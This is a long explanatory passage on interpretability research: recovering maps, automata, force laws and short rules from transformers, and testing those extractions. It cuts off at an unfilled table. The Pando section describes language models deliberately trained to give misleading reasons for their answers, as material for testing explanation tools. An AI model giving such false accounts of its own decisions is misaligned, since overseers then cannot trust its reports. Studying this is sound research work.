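Vafa and colleagues conclude that none of the transformers is coherent at any threshold. This conclusion is convincing for the two transformers trained on shortest paths, which never scored above 48% on either distinction measure. For the random-walk transformer, the fault at a threshold of 0.01% is much smaller than a reader would expect from the headline figure of 50%.

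Varied training data also helped in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, and one trained on synthetic games scored 98%, although the two had scored about equally on older tests.

### Forced detours

The researchers then replaced some of the transformer's turns with other legal ones that still left a way to reach the destination. Each step had a fixed probability of a replacement. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid, first when the replacement was chosen at random and, after the slash, when it was the legal turn that the transformer rated lowest.

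| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 / 99 | 69 / 66 | 8 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 / 96 | 52 / 64 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Random walks | 99 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 93 | 74 / 51 |

The 1% condition replaced 1% of turns, although Quanta Magazine described it as blocking 1% of the streets. The average shortest-path training route has about 38 turns, so roughly 32% of routes of that length would include at least one replaced turn. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one replaced turn was usually enough to make a route invalid.

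Shortest-path training data almost never includes a car that has left the best route, so the detours, like the dedicated test sets for the welfare benefit, test situations that hardly affected the model's score in training.

### Rebuilding the map

To draw the map that a transformer's routes imply, Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes and processed them as follows:

1. Start with Manhattan's real intersections and no streets.
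2. Follow a route turn by turn, using streets already on the new map where they fit.
3. If no street fits and the intersection already has four outgoing streets, abandon the route.
4. Otherwise, add the real street in that direction if there is one.
5. If there is none, add a false street to an intersection within half a mile, choosing the one that lets the route continue longest.

The map recovered from the random-walk transformer's routes contains physically impossible streets. Some leave an intersection towards the north-west but end up to the east of it, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below.

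The false streets depend partly on the reconstruction algorithm, which has to choose an end point for each illegal turn because the turn does not show where the car is supposed to have gone. Vafa and colleagues argue that their algorithm favours the transformer, because it adds a false street only when no real one fits and would produce only real streets from valid routes. They also tried looser limits on the number and length of streets, and every version of the map was incoherent. As a control, they took a set of valid routes and changed one direction in enough of them to match the transformer's share of faulty routes. The map rebuilt from this set was much closer to the real one.

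The control shows that isolated errors cannot explain the false streets. It does not rule out that the model has the right map but loses track of the car's position. Such a model could keep making turns that match no street near where the algorithm has placed the car.

The procedure also abandoned 1,987 of the 6,400 routes used to build the published map, so the map cannot reproduce 31% of them. Only about 20% of the 6,400 routes (1,280) were invalid on the real map. At least 700 valid routes therefore did not fit the new map, presumably because false streets had taken the place of real ones. With up to eight streets per intersection and a limit of one mile, the procedure abandoned 1,323 routes.

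### A faithful map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the random-walk transformer's internal values over many visits to each intersection, which gave one characteristic pattern per intersection. On new rides, the pattern closest to the model's internal values gave the car's true position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

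They then tested whether the transformer uses these patterns. When the car was one turn from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another, from which a different turn leads to the destination. The transformer chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 trials. It chose that turn in 8% of trials when they inserted patterns for random intersections instead, and never when they left the original pattern in place. To test for streets, they inserted the pattern for an intersection, supplied a turn, and recorded which intersection's pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection.

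The illegal turns have another cause. The patterns overlap, and the signal for the true position weakens when a ride is long and the destination is still far away. Training almost never includes such rides. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then become dominant, and the transformer may choose a turn that is legal only at that intersection. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 52.4% to 69.1%.

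They also examined 146 pairs from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the transformer's internal values put both histories at the correct intersection. Failing the test therefore does not show that a model has confused two places, because the error may arise during the continuation.

This evidence favours a different extracted structure for the random-walk transformer, one that combines the real map with a position tracker that sometimes makes mistakes. This structure has better internal fidelity than the map with flyovers. The real map alone would not be enough, because it allows no illegal turns and so has an error agreement of 0. The original verdict is much better supported for the other two transformers. The same decoding method reached 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections after training on shortest paths, and 17.1% after training on noisy ones.

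A transformer can also be trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, a method called *next-latent prediction*. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that this makes the rebuilt map visibly closer to the real one. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two equally small random-walk transformers, the method raised the share of streets they could decode from 81.9% to 94.8%, but raised the compression score only from 52.3% to 55.6%.

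### Searching for counterexamples

The Manhattan procedure builds a map but doesn't look for routes on which the map and the transformer disagree. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) had already made this kind of search part of the extraction, for networks that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it.

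The method uses L*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987, which learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question. One is whether a given string belongs to the language, and running the network answers it. The other is whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network and, if not, on which string they differ. No practical method answers that exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it:

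1. Group the network's internal states into clusters, starting with a single cluster. The clusters and the moves between them form a second automaton.
2. Look for a string on which the second automaton and the one from L* disagree.
3. Run the network on that string. If the L* automaton is wrong, return the string to L* as a counterexample. If the clusters are at fault, split one of them and search again.

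One network learned to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats allowed and letters scattered among them. It classified all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within ten seconds L* produced an automaton for exactly this rule, so the automaton's fidelity was 100% on both sets. About 85 seconds later the search found the string "aca11", which the network accepts although it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The network therefore did not follow the rule exactly, which the 22,000 examples had not revealed. After 400 seconds the method had produced a 118-state automaton that matched the network on more than 99.9% of random strings, but had not established that the two were equivalent.

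The search can be useful even when extraction fails. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, also had perfect training and test scores. In 1.6 seconds the method found that this network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign, while 400 seconds of random sampling found no new counterexample. But the best automaton extracted from the network, which had 134 states, agreed with it on the training strings only slightly more often than chance.

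*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) considers a weaker property than equivalence, called soundness, which requires the model's chosen move to be legal after every valid history. The paper notes that no method is guaranteed to learn the exact automaton from valid examples alone, even for languages as simple as these, but that learning a sound model is possible in theory.

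### Orbits and laws of force

Planets do not have a finite number of states, so the automaton tests do not apply. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead examined what a trained model learns from further training. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it on a small amount of new data to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance.

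The predicted forces were inaccurate. To find the law behind them, the researchers used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

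The objection about reconstruction applies here too. The researchers again included a control, running the same regression on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The regression recovered Newton's law for every sample. This shows that the regression works, but unlike the transformer, the control did not have to infer the masses from a series of positions. Symbolic regression also returns its best formula even when no simple one fits well. The results are good evidence that the predicted forces do not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the transformer computes anything like a cosine of a cosine.

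Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such models learn instead when they trained Othello models further to predict the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true one. A model of the four-junction town would make the same kind of mistake if it confused A with C. But a model that groups places by their legal moves may still have a full map. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk transformer had similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns, though it could still tell those intersections apart.

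Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure on orbits partly to the way the transformer received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler one-planet systems, with continuous coordinates and some added noise, and varied how many past positions the transformer could use. They then measured how well a linear formula could read certain quantities from its internal values:

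| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws step by step. With 100 positions, the transformer's internal values instead described the whole ellipse, as Kepler did, and its long-range predictions were more accurate. Both descriptions are correct, so a test for forces alone would have scored the more accurate model lower. A linear readout also shows only that the information is present, not that the transformer uses it. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own method, which can test only for a structure that the evaluator has specified in advance.

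## Short rules recovered from language-model text classifiers

Vafa and colleagues knew which street map and which law of force to test for. Nobody can write down in advance the structure that a language model should contain once it has learned to spot toxic comments. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, therefore start from words that the model's own activations suggest, and combine a few of them into a rule that imitates the model's answers. (Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input.)

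The main source models are copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small general-purpose language model, each trained further on one classification task. Six of the tasks are yes-or-no questions: whether a text message is spam, whether a tweet is positive, whether a sentence is formal, whether an IMDB film review is positive, whether an online comment is toxic, and whether a headline is sarcastic. None of these tasks has a reference rule, so accuracy means agreement with the labels in the data set.

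### Reading activations as words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token's position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix U converts a position's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token.

The *Jacobian lens* extends this readout to earlier layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the words that a model is ready to produce, now or later. For each layer, the lens needs a matrix J that estimates how a small change in that layer's numbers affects the last layer's numbers, at the same position and at later ones. J is an average over many texts. If *h* is the list of numbers at one position, then:

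word scores = U · norm(J · *h*)

Here "norm" is the rescaling step that the model always applies before U. The highest-scoring words don't have to appear in the text. For example, in one tweet, the lens returned "amazing" at the token "soooo".

J-Miner estimates J for each classifier from 1,000 Wikipedia passages and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the classifier on a text and read every position of that text in the last ten of its 24 layers. Keep the three highest-scoring words at each position in each layer.
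2. Discard single characters and any word that names the task or its answers, such as "spam" or "toxic".
3. Pool the remaining words. Each word becomes a variable, with the value 1 if it appears anywhere in the pool and 0 if it does not.
4. Drop words that appear for fewer than 3% of the texts, rank the others and keep the top *K*. The number *K* is the *variable budget*.
5. Fit a rule that predicts the classifier's answers from these *K* variables.

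The ranking compares how often a word appears among the texts that the classifier labels "yes" and among those it labels "no". Suppose the lens returns "cash" for 60% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and for 10% of the others, a gap of 50 points. The rule "spam if 'cash' appears" matches the classifier on 60% of the first group and 90% of the second, an average of 75%. Gao and colleagues prove that the best rule using one variable always averages 50% plus half that variable's gap, so the ranking puts the best single variable first.

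The rule itself takes one of two forms. A Boolean rule joins at most five conditions with "and" and "or", and a condition may require that a word is absent. "Not bad" then means only that the lens did not return "bad". A scorecard adds up weights:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ, where k = K

Each *c* is the value of a variable, each *w* is its weight and *b* is a starting score. The answer is "yes" if *z* is above 0. J-Miner finds the weights by logistic regression, with the classifier's answers as the targets.

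Gao and colleagues measure the rule's fidelity to the classifier on new texts. They also look for the smallest budget that reaches a chosen fidelity. Finding it is NP-hard in general, but a computer can try every variable alone and every pair. To match the classifier on 90% of the texts used for fitting, a scorecard needs one variable for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. The other three tasks need at least three. These minimums may not hold on new texts. J-Miner's two-variable rule for toxicity matched the classifier on only 86.0% of new comments.

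### Results on six tasks

As a baseline, Gao and colleagues fitted the same kind of scorecard to literal words, with variables that record whether a word occurs in the text. All columns after the first give fidelity:

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Majority baseline | 16 literal words | 1 variable | 16 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Tweet sentiment | 90.5% | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 84.3% |
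| Formality | 94.8% | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 92.0% | 53.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 88.8% |

One variable from the activations predicts the classifier's decisions better on average than 16 literal words, but the results vary widely. For sarcasm, a single variable is only 3.5 points better than always giving the same answer, and even 16 variables fail to predict a quarter of the classifier's decisions. With 64 variables, agreement on sarcasm rises to 82.8%, but that is too many variables for a short rule. The Boolean rules, with at most five conditions, average 86.0%.

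The method also worked on other small models. Gao and colleagues tried six classifiers from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families on four of the tasks. With 16 variables, fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3%, always at least 11.5 points above literal words. The advantage was only 0.7 points on HateXplain, a hate-speech task with three possible answers, where the scorecard reached 66.0% and literal words 65.3%.

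A variable's name is a poor guide to when it has the value 1. On average, the named word occurs in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable is 1. Mean fidelity hardly changed (88.6%) when the researchers refitted the scorecards without those cases, but it fell to 63.3% when they kept only those cases. Someone who applied the printed rule by searching texts for "hate" or "cash" would therefore be using a different and much worse rule.

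The choice of lens affected readability more than fidelity. Gao and colleagues also tried applying U directly at every layer (the direct readout) and training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into thousands of features. Mean fidelity over four tasks was 89.9% with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% with the direct readout and 91.7% with the autoencoder. But 63 of the 64 variables from the Jacobian lens were complete English words, compared with 24 of 64 from the direct readout, which also selected fragments such as "pekt". The three methods produced different sets of variables but about equally faithful rules, so fidelity alone cannot show which set, if any, the classifier relies on.

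A variable could also predict the verdict well because it reflects a verdict that the classifier has already computed. Gao and colleagues provide some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. At layer 14, the label scores at the position where the classifier outputs its answer matched the final verdict for only 55% to 60% of tweets, reviews and comments. Rules that used positions within the text at the same layer matched it for 83% to 89%. The classifier might still compute a summary judgement within the text, for example at a full stop. Excluding all positions without letters or digits reduced fidelity for toxicity from 90.5% to 84.7%, so these positions contribute some of the signal, but not most of it.

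The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens's readouts are most informative in the middle layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. J-Miner reads up to the last layer, so its rules could depend on less informative readouts. However, a rule from layer 14 alone, about 60% of the way through the model J-Miner reads, loses less than two points on these three tasks.

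### A control fitted to the correct labels

The scorecards' fidelity of 88.8% might only mean that both they and the classifiers are fairly good at the tasks. To test this, Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's answers. These control scorecards had a mean fidelity of 88.7%.

The classifiers' errors separate the rules a little better. Across the six test sets, the classifiers were wrong on 281 of 3,300 texts. The published scores also allow a calculation of fidelity on the other 3,019:

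| Rule | Mean fidelity | Fidelity where the classifier is right | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 variables, fitted to the classifier | 88.8% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| Same variables, fitted to correct labels | 88.7% | 90.1% | 63.7% |
| 16 literal words | 71.7% | 71.6% | 50.9% |

The scorecard reproduced 186 of the classifier's errors, the control 179 and the literal words 143. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would reproduce about half of the errors. The scorecard does clearly better, but on a third of the texts that the classifier gets wrong, it gives the correct answer and so misdescribes the classifier. It reproduced seven more errors than the control overall, but one fewer on sarcasm.

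Fitting the weights to the classifier's answers therefore added very little, probably in large part because of how the researchers chose the texts. For five of the six tasks, they fitted the scorecard on 2,400 texts, 1,800 of which had been used to train the classifier. If the classifier had learned the right label for all 1,800 and did as well on the other 600 as on the test texts, its answers would be wrong on only about 2% of the 2,400, leaving the scorecard almost no errors to learn from. Fitting the scorecard on texts the classifier was not trained on would be a fairer test of what the classifier's answers can add.

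The control still depends on the classifier, because its variables come from the classifier's activations and the researchers selected them using the classifier's answers. Both scorecards reproduce far more errors than literal words do, which suggests that the activations carry information about where the classifier goes wrong, whichever targets are used to set the weights. A researcher could test how much of this information is specific to one classifier by reading the variables from a second classifier trained on the same task and counting how many of the first one's errors they reproduce.

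### A negative tweet, step by step

The tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", which the classifier labels negative, illustrates the two kinds of rule. The lens returns "amazing" at "soooo". It also returns "bad" and "worse", although "worse" does not occur in the tweet.

The scorecard gives "amazing" a positive weight, but the negative weights for "bad" and "worse" together outweigh it. The total, −2.255, is below 0, so the scorecard also predicts "negative". Because the weights come from a logistic regression, this total corresponds to a probability of about 9% for "positive".

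The Boolean rule also outputs "negative", but for a different reason. It outputs "positive" only if "bad" and "worse" are both absent, and both are present. The two rules could therefore disagree on an edited tweet. If an edit switched off "bad" and left "worse" on, the Boolean rule would still output "negative", while the scorecard's output would depend on whether the weight of "worse" still outweighed "amazing" and the starting score. Both rules match the classifier on the original tweet, so that match does not favour either one.

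The pooled list also leaves out context, as the word "amazing" shows. In "soooo bad" the drawn-out word strengthens the criticism, but the scorecard counts it in the film's favour. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens returns a loose collection of words without showing how they relate, and that some of its readouts make no sense to a human. J-Miner discards even more information because it merges all positions and layers.

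### Deleting words

The next example tests a rule's prediction by changing the text. For one comment that the classifier calls toxic, the lens returns "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". The scorecard gives "hate" a positive weight, so it predicts that deleting those words will make the comment look less toxic to the classifier. As a comparison, Gao and colleagues deleted two words at random, which happened to be "won" and "best". The classifier's margin in this table is its score for "toxic" minus its score for "non-toxic":

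| Version of the comment | Classifier's margin | Scorecard | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +7.00 | +4.24 | toxic |
| Without "dark" and "shameless" | −6.13 | −1.31 | non-toxic |
| Without "won" and "best" | still positive | +4.24 | toxic |

This is a striking match, but the full experiment gave much weaker results. For each suitable text, the researchers found the variable that contributed most to the scorecard's total and deleted the words at which the lens had returned it. They then checked whether the classifier's margin moved in the direction the scorecard predicted, and compared this with random deletions of the same number of words:

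| Task | Texts tested | Predicted direction, chosen words | Predicted direction, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 164 of 300 | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| Tweet sentiment | 401 of 600 | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Formality | 263 of 600 | 57.0% | 46.4% |
| Film reviews | 482 of 600 | 51.5% | 39.0% |
| Toxicity | 219 of 600 | 59.4% | 37.9% |
| Sarcasm | 545 of 600 | 68.4% | 61.7% |

The chosen words beat random words on every task, by 12.5 points on average, and the confidence intervals all exclude zero. But the prediction was right for only about 61% of texts on average. In the other 39%, removing the words behind the scorecard's most important piece of evidence left the margin unchanged or moved it the wrong way. The test checks only whether the margin moves in the right direction, a much weaker requirement than the change of verdict in the example. It excludes texts with no active variable and texts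 where the deletion would have removed at least half the words.

Deleting random words is also a weak control, because many of them will be words like "the" or "on", while the lens tends to pick out words with some emotional charge. A stricter control would delete equally charged words that the lens had not linked to the chosen variable.

The deletion shows that "dark" and "shameless" matter to the classifier, but even a perfect result would not show that the classifier uses the activation that the lens reads as "hate". Removing the two words switched off "hate" and three other variables at once, along with anything else the words had contributed. The words could influence the verdict by one route and the "hate" readout by another, and deleting them would still change both. Gao and colleagues therefore claim only that the words are relevant to the classifier's behaviour.

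Isolating it requires changing the activations while leaving the text alone. Gurnee and colleagues did this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens returned "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" part of the activations with the "Rugby" part and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. A similar test of the toxicity classifier would remove "hate" from the activations at "dark" and "shameless" and measure how far the margin falls. If the margin hardly moved, "hate" would be a result of the verdict rather than a reason for it.

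### Better verdicts from worse evidence

The scorecards described so far all need the classifier's activations to set their variables. Gao and colleagues also built a standalone version, in which a separate text encoder with 33 million parameters predicts the 16 variables directly from the text. They kept the scorecard's weights fixed. They trained one encoder only to predict the variables, and a second to also match the classifier's decisions through an extra output, which they removed after training.

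The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measured how well an encoder recovered the evidence. The *concept F1* is the average F1 score over the variables, and 1 is perfect.

| Where the variables come from | Fidelity | Concept F1 | Corrections | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's activations | 88.8% | – | – | – |
| Encoder trained on variables | 91.1% | .686 | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| Encoder trained on variables and verdicts | 93.3% | .655 | 8.3% | 3.9% |

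The scorecard agrees with the classifier more often when it uses the second encoder's values for the 16 variables than when it uses the real ones, even though many of the encoder's values are wrong. The encoder gets all 16 variables right for only 17.1% of the texts and gets an average of 4.2 wrong per text.

The last two columns explain how this is possible. A *correction* is a text on which the scorecard disagreed with the classifier when it used the real values and agrees when it uses the encoder's. A *harm* is the reverse. All other texts leave fidelity unchanged, so:

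change in fidelity = corrections − harms

For the second encoder this is 8.3 − 3.9 = 4.4 points. A wrong variable does harm only if it helps push the total across 0, away from the classifier's verdict. When the second encoder changed the total, the change was towards the classifier's verdict 91.0% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the first encoder. If the encoder's mistakes were unrelated to the verdict, they would push the total in both directions.

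For the tweet about *Twilight*, for example, the first encoder drops "amazing" and switches on seven additional negative variables, which changes the total from −2.255 to −8.782. The tweet is still classified as negative, but the probability of "positive" falls from about 9% to about 0.02%. The encoder's output misrepresents the classifier's activations for at least eight of the 16 variables.

The encoders probably pick up the overall tone of a text and then switch on the variables that go with it. In the extreme case, an encoder could predict the verdict itself, switch on every variable that supports it and switch off the rest. Fidelity could then reach 100% even though the list of evidence would be worthless. Sarcasm comes closest to this case, with the second encoder's lowest concept F1 (.363) and its largest gain in fidelity (from 75.0% to 89.3%). There, the encoder corrected 125 of the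 scorecard's 150 disagreements with the classifier and introduced 39 new ones.

Another comparison suggests that the scorecard contributes little to these verdicts. Gao and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder to imitate the classifier directly, without variables or a scorecard. It reached 92.8% fidelity and did not differ significantly from the second encoder on any task. This standalone version suits someone who wants an imitation of the classifier that takes little compute, but the version with 88.8% fidelity is better for finding out what the classifier's activations contain.

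### Neurons and concepts as conditions

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracted rules from a 66-million-parameter model that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Each condition in a rule tests whether a single neuron, one of the units that make up a layer, is on or off. For each emotion, the method finds the neurons that best separate its tweets from the rest, sets a threshold for each neuron and fits a decision tree to the resulting on-off patterns.

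The rules from the last layer classified 80.58% of the tweets correctly, and the model 80.59%. Geng and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules are faithful to the model, but two classifiers with these accuracies could agree on as few as 61% of the tweets. The paper reports fidelity only for its smaller benchmarks, where it ranges from 90.3% to 92.7%.

A condition such as "neuron 212 is above 0.4" also means nothing to a reader. Geng and colleagues therefore mask words in the tweets and record which ones make a condition false when masked. For sadness, these include "sad", "lost" and "depression". Used as a keyword list, the words identify sad tweets with an F1 of 0.499, which is better than the 0.297 of a standard emotion dictionary but still poor. J-Miner's rules also lose accuracy when literal words replace the activations.

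*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules without using activations. Its source models are guardrails, language models that check prompts for harmful content. A second language model proposes reasons for and against each decision, and a filter keeps only the reasons that fit the words LIME identifies as important. For example, one guardrail wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The method's explanation was that the prompt is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context". The method then merges many such explanations into general rules.

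Fidelity ranged from 57% to 98% across two guardrails and seven data sets. The highest figures come from collections such as HarmBench, which consist almost entirely of harmful requests, so a rule that labels every request harmful would probably score about as well. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, fidelity was 74% for one guardrail and 60% for the other.

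Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether people can use the rules. They showed 18 of their coworkers a set of rules and asked them to predict a guardrail's decisions on ten XSTest prompts. Those who saw the new rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw rules from an older, word-based method, and the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that the rules are faithful but hard to understand. The rules' low fidelity on this data set is part of the problem, because someone who applied them perfectly could expect to predict only 60% or 74% of the decisions, depending on the guardrail.

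## Hidden decision trees trained into language models

Gajcin and colleagues could check how often their rules matched a guardrail's decisions, but not whether the rules gave the real reasons for those decisions, because nobody knows them. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* notes that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so researchers cannot check an explanation against them directly.

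When researchers train a known rule into a model, they can check the features and limits in an extracted rule against the known one, as well as comparing the extracted rule's answers with the model's. They first need to confirm that the model follows the known rule, because it may have learned the rule only partly, as happened with the welfare benefit.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to answer yes or no, each according to its own randomly generated decision tree. The three scenarios are whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system leads to a policy violation. Each scenario has ten fields. For a car, five fields have two possible values (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition) and five are numbers (year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price).

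A tree of depth *d* uses *d* fields, and every path through it tests each of them once. A depth-4 tree therefore has 15 tests and 16 end points. Zhong and colleagues set numerical limits near the median, which makes the end points about equally common. They also ensured that 40% to 60% of cases get a "yes". They trained 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth (1 to 4) and type of explanation.

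Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples written in about 1,000 different wordings. They kept a model only if it agreed with its planted tree on more than 95% of 2,000 new cases, so the tree has a fidelity above 95% to the model. This check is a little loose for the deepest trees, because one end point of a depth-4 tree covers about 6% of cases, and a model could get most of those wrong and still pass. Zhong and colleagues published the trees and the scored cases, so anyone can measure fidelity at each end point.

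### Truthful, misleading and missing explanations

A tool that reads a model's activations may seem to reveal a hidden rule that asking the model would also have revealed. Zhong and colleagues call this the *elicitation confounder*. To control for it, they trained a third of the models to add a truthful reason after each answer, a third to add a misleading reason, and a third to give only the answer.

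In one example, the planted tree depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. A truthful model and a misleading model both correctly answer "yes". The truthful model gives these three factors as its reasons, while the misleading model cites the user's authorisation, the complexity of the request and the user's trust score. These false reasons come from a second tree that shares no fields with the planted one.

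To obtain a reason, the evaluator starts the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model continue for ten tokens.

### From ten cases to a score

The test has four steps:

1. Draw 100 cases, half with the answer "yes", and pick ten at random.
2. Give GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, those ten cases with the fine-tuned model's answers. It may also receive the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. GPT-5.1 then writes a rule in plain English.
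3. Have a second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, apply this rule to the other 90 cases.
4. Compare the resulting answers with the fine-tuned model's.

*Held-out accuracy* is the share of the 90 answers that match the model's. Despite its name, it measures fidelity, because it compares the answers with the model's rather than the tree's. Each model departs from its tree on less than 5% of cases, so a rule's agreement with the model and its agreement with the tree can differ by about five points at most.

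*Field F1* compares the fields that the written rule mentions with the fields that really affect the decision:

precision = relevant fields mentioned / all fields mentioned

recall = relevant fields mentioned / all relevant fields

field F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Zhong and colleagues test whether a field is relevant by replacing its value 10,000 times while keeping the other fields fixed. They count the field as relevant if more than 1% of the replacements change the answer. The field F1 score does not measure whether the rule's limits, the direction of each test or the way the tests combine are correct.

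### Two rules for buying cars

Zhong and colleagues print two complete examples from the car scenario. In both, GPT-5.1 also received importance scores for the fields.

One planted tree has depth 1 and tests only miles per gallon. The model refused the six visible cars with 35, 45, 55, 55, 58 and 59 miles per gallon and bought the four with 25, 27, 29 and 30. GPT-5.1 wrote the rule "buy if and only if the car does at most 32 miles per gallon". The rule was wrong on three of 90 held-out cases, an accuracy of 97%.

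The rule uses the right field, so its field F1 is 100%. But any limit from 30 to 34 would have fitted the ten cases just as well. Zhong and colleagues do not report the planted limit. The values run evenly from 10 to 60, so a limit at the median would mean buying cars below 35 miles per gallon. The extracted rule would then be wrong about cars with 33 or 34, roughly 4% of the total, close to the observed error rate.

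Assuming that limit, we can construct a case where the tree and the rule disagree. Both output "buy" for a real held-out car, a white 2019 Toyota with 560 horsepower that does 25 miles per gallon. If the car did 34 miles per gallon instead, the tree would still output "buy", but the rule would output "don't buy". A reversed rule, "buy if the car does more than 32 miles per gallon", would also have a field F1 of 100%, but its held-out accuracy would be only 3%.

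GPT-5.1 also received what looked like the model's own reasons, such as "no, because the mpg is 35". These are weak evidence because, when one field clearly had the highest importance score, the tool put that field's name in the opening words and the model only finished the sentence.

The other planted tree has depth 3 and uses colour, horsepower and drivetrain. GPT-5.1 wrote "buy if and only if the car is white and has front-wheel drive", and held-out accuracy was 75%. Precision is 100%, recall is 67% and field F1 is 80%. This invented tree, with a limit of 350 horsepower, fits the published cases and the score:

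| Car | Tree, up to 350 hp | Tree, above 350 hp | Extracted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, front-wheel drive | buy | buy | buy |
| White, all-wheel drive | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Black, front-wheel drive | buy | refuse | refuse |
| Black, all-wheel drive | refuse | buy | refuse |

The rule matches the tree at six of the tree's eight end points. For a black front-wheel-drive car with 200 horsepower, the tree's decision is to buy and the rule's is to refuse. The rule leaves out horsepower, although GPT-5.1 had been given the tool's importance scores, which ranked horsepower second, above colour. GPT-5.1's instructions were to start with one or two fields and add more only if needed.

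### Which tools helped

The tools work as follows:

- *Gradient* measures how strongly a tiny change in the numbers representing each word would shift the model's preference for "yes" over "no", then adds up the results for each field.
- *RelP*, short for relevance patching, does the same with a modified calculation.
- The *logit lens* is the direct readout that Gao and colleagues also tried, which turns the activations at each layer into words.
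- The *sparse autoencoder* tool lists the autoencoder features that matter most for the answer, each with a ready-made description.
- The *circuit tracer* draws a graph of features leading from the input to the answer.

*Tree vote* is a baseline that uses neither GPT-5.1 nor the model's activations. It generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the ten visible answers, and takes a vote among the rest.

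The next table gives held-out accuracy in percent. The single-depth and all-depths columns are for the models trained without explanations. The last two columns give the other models' accuracy, averaged over depths.

| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | All depths | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
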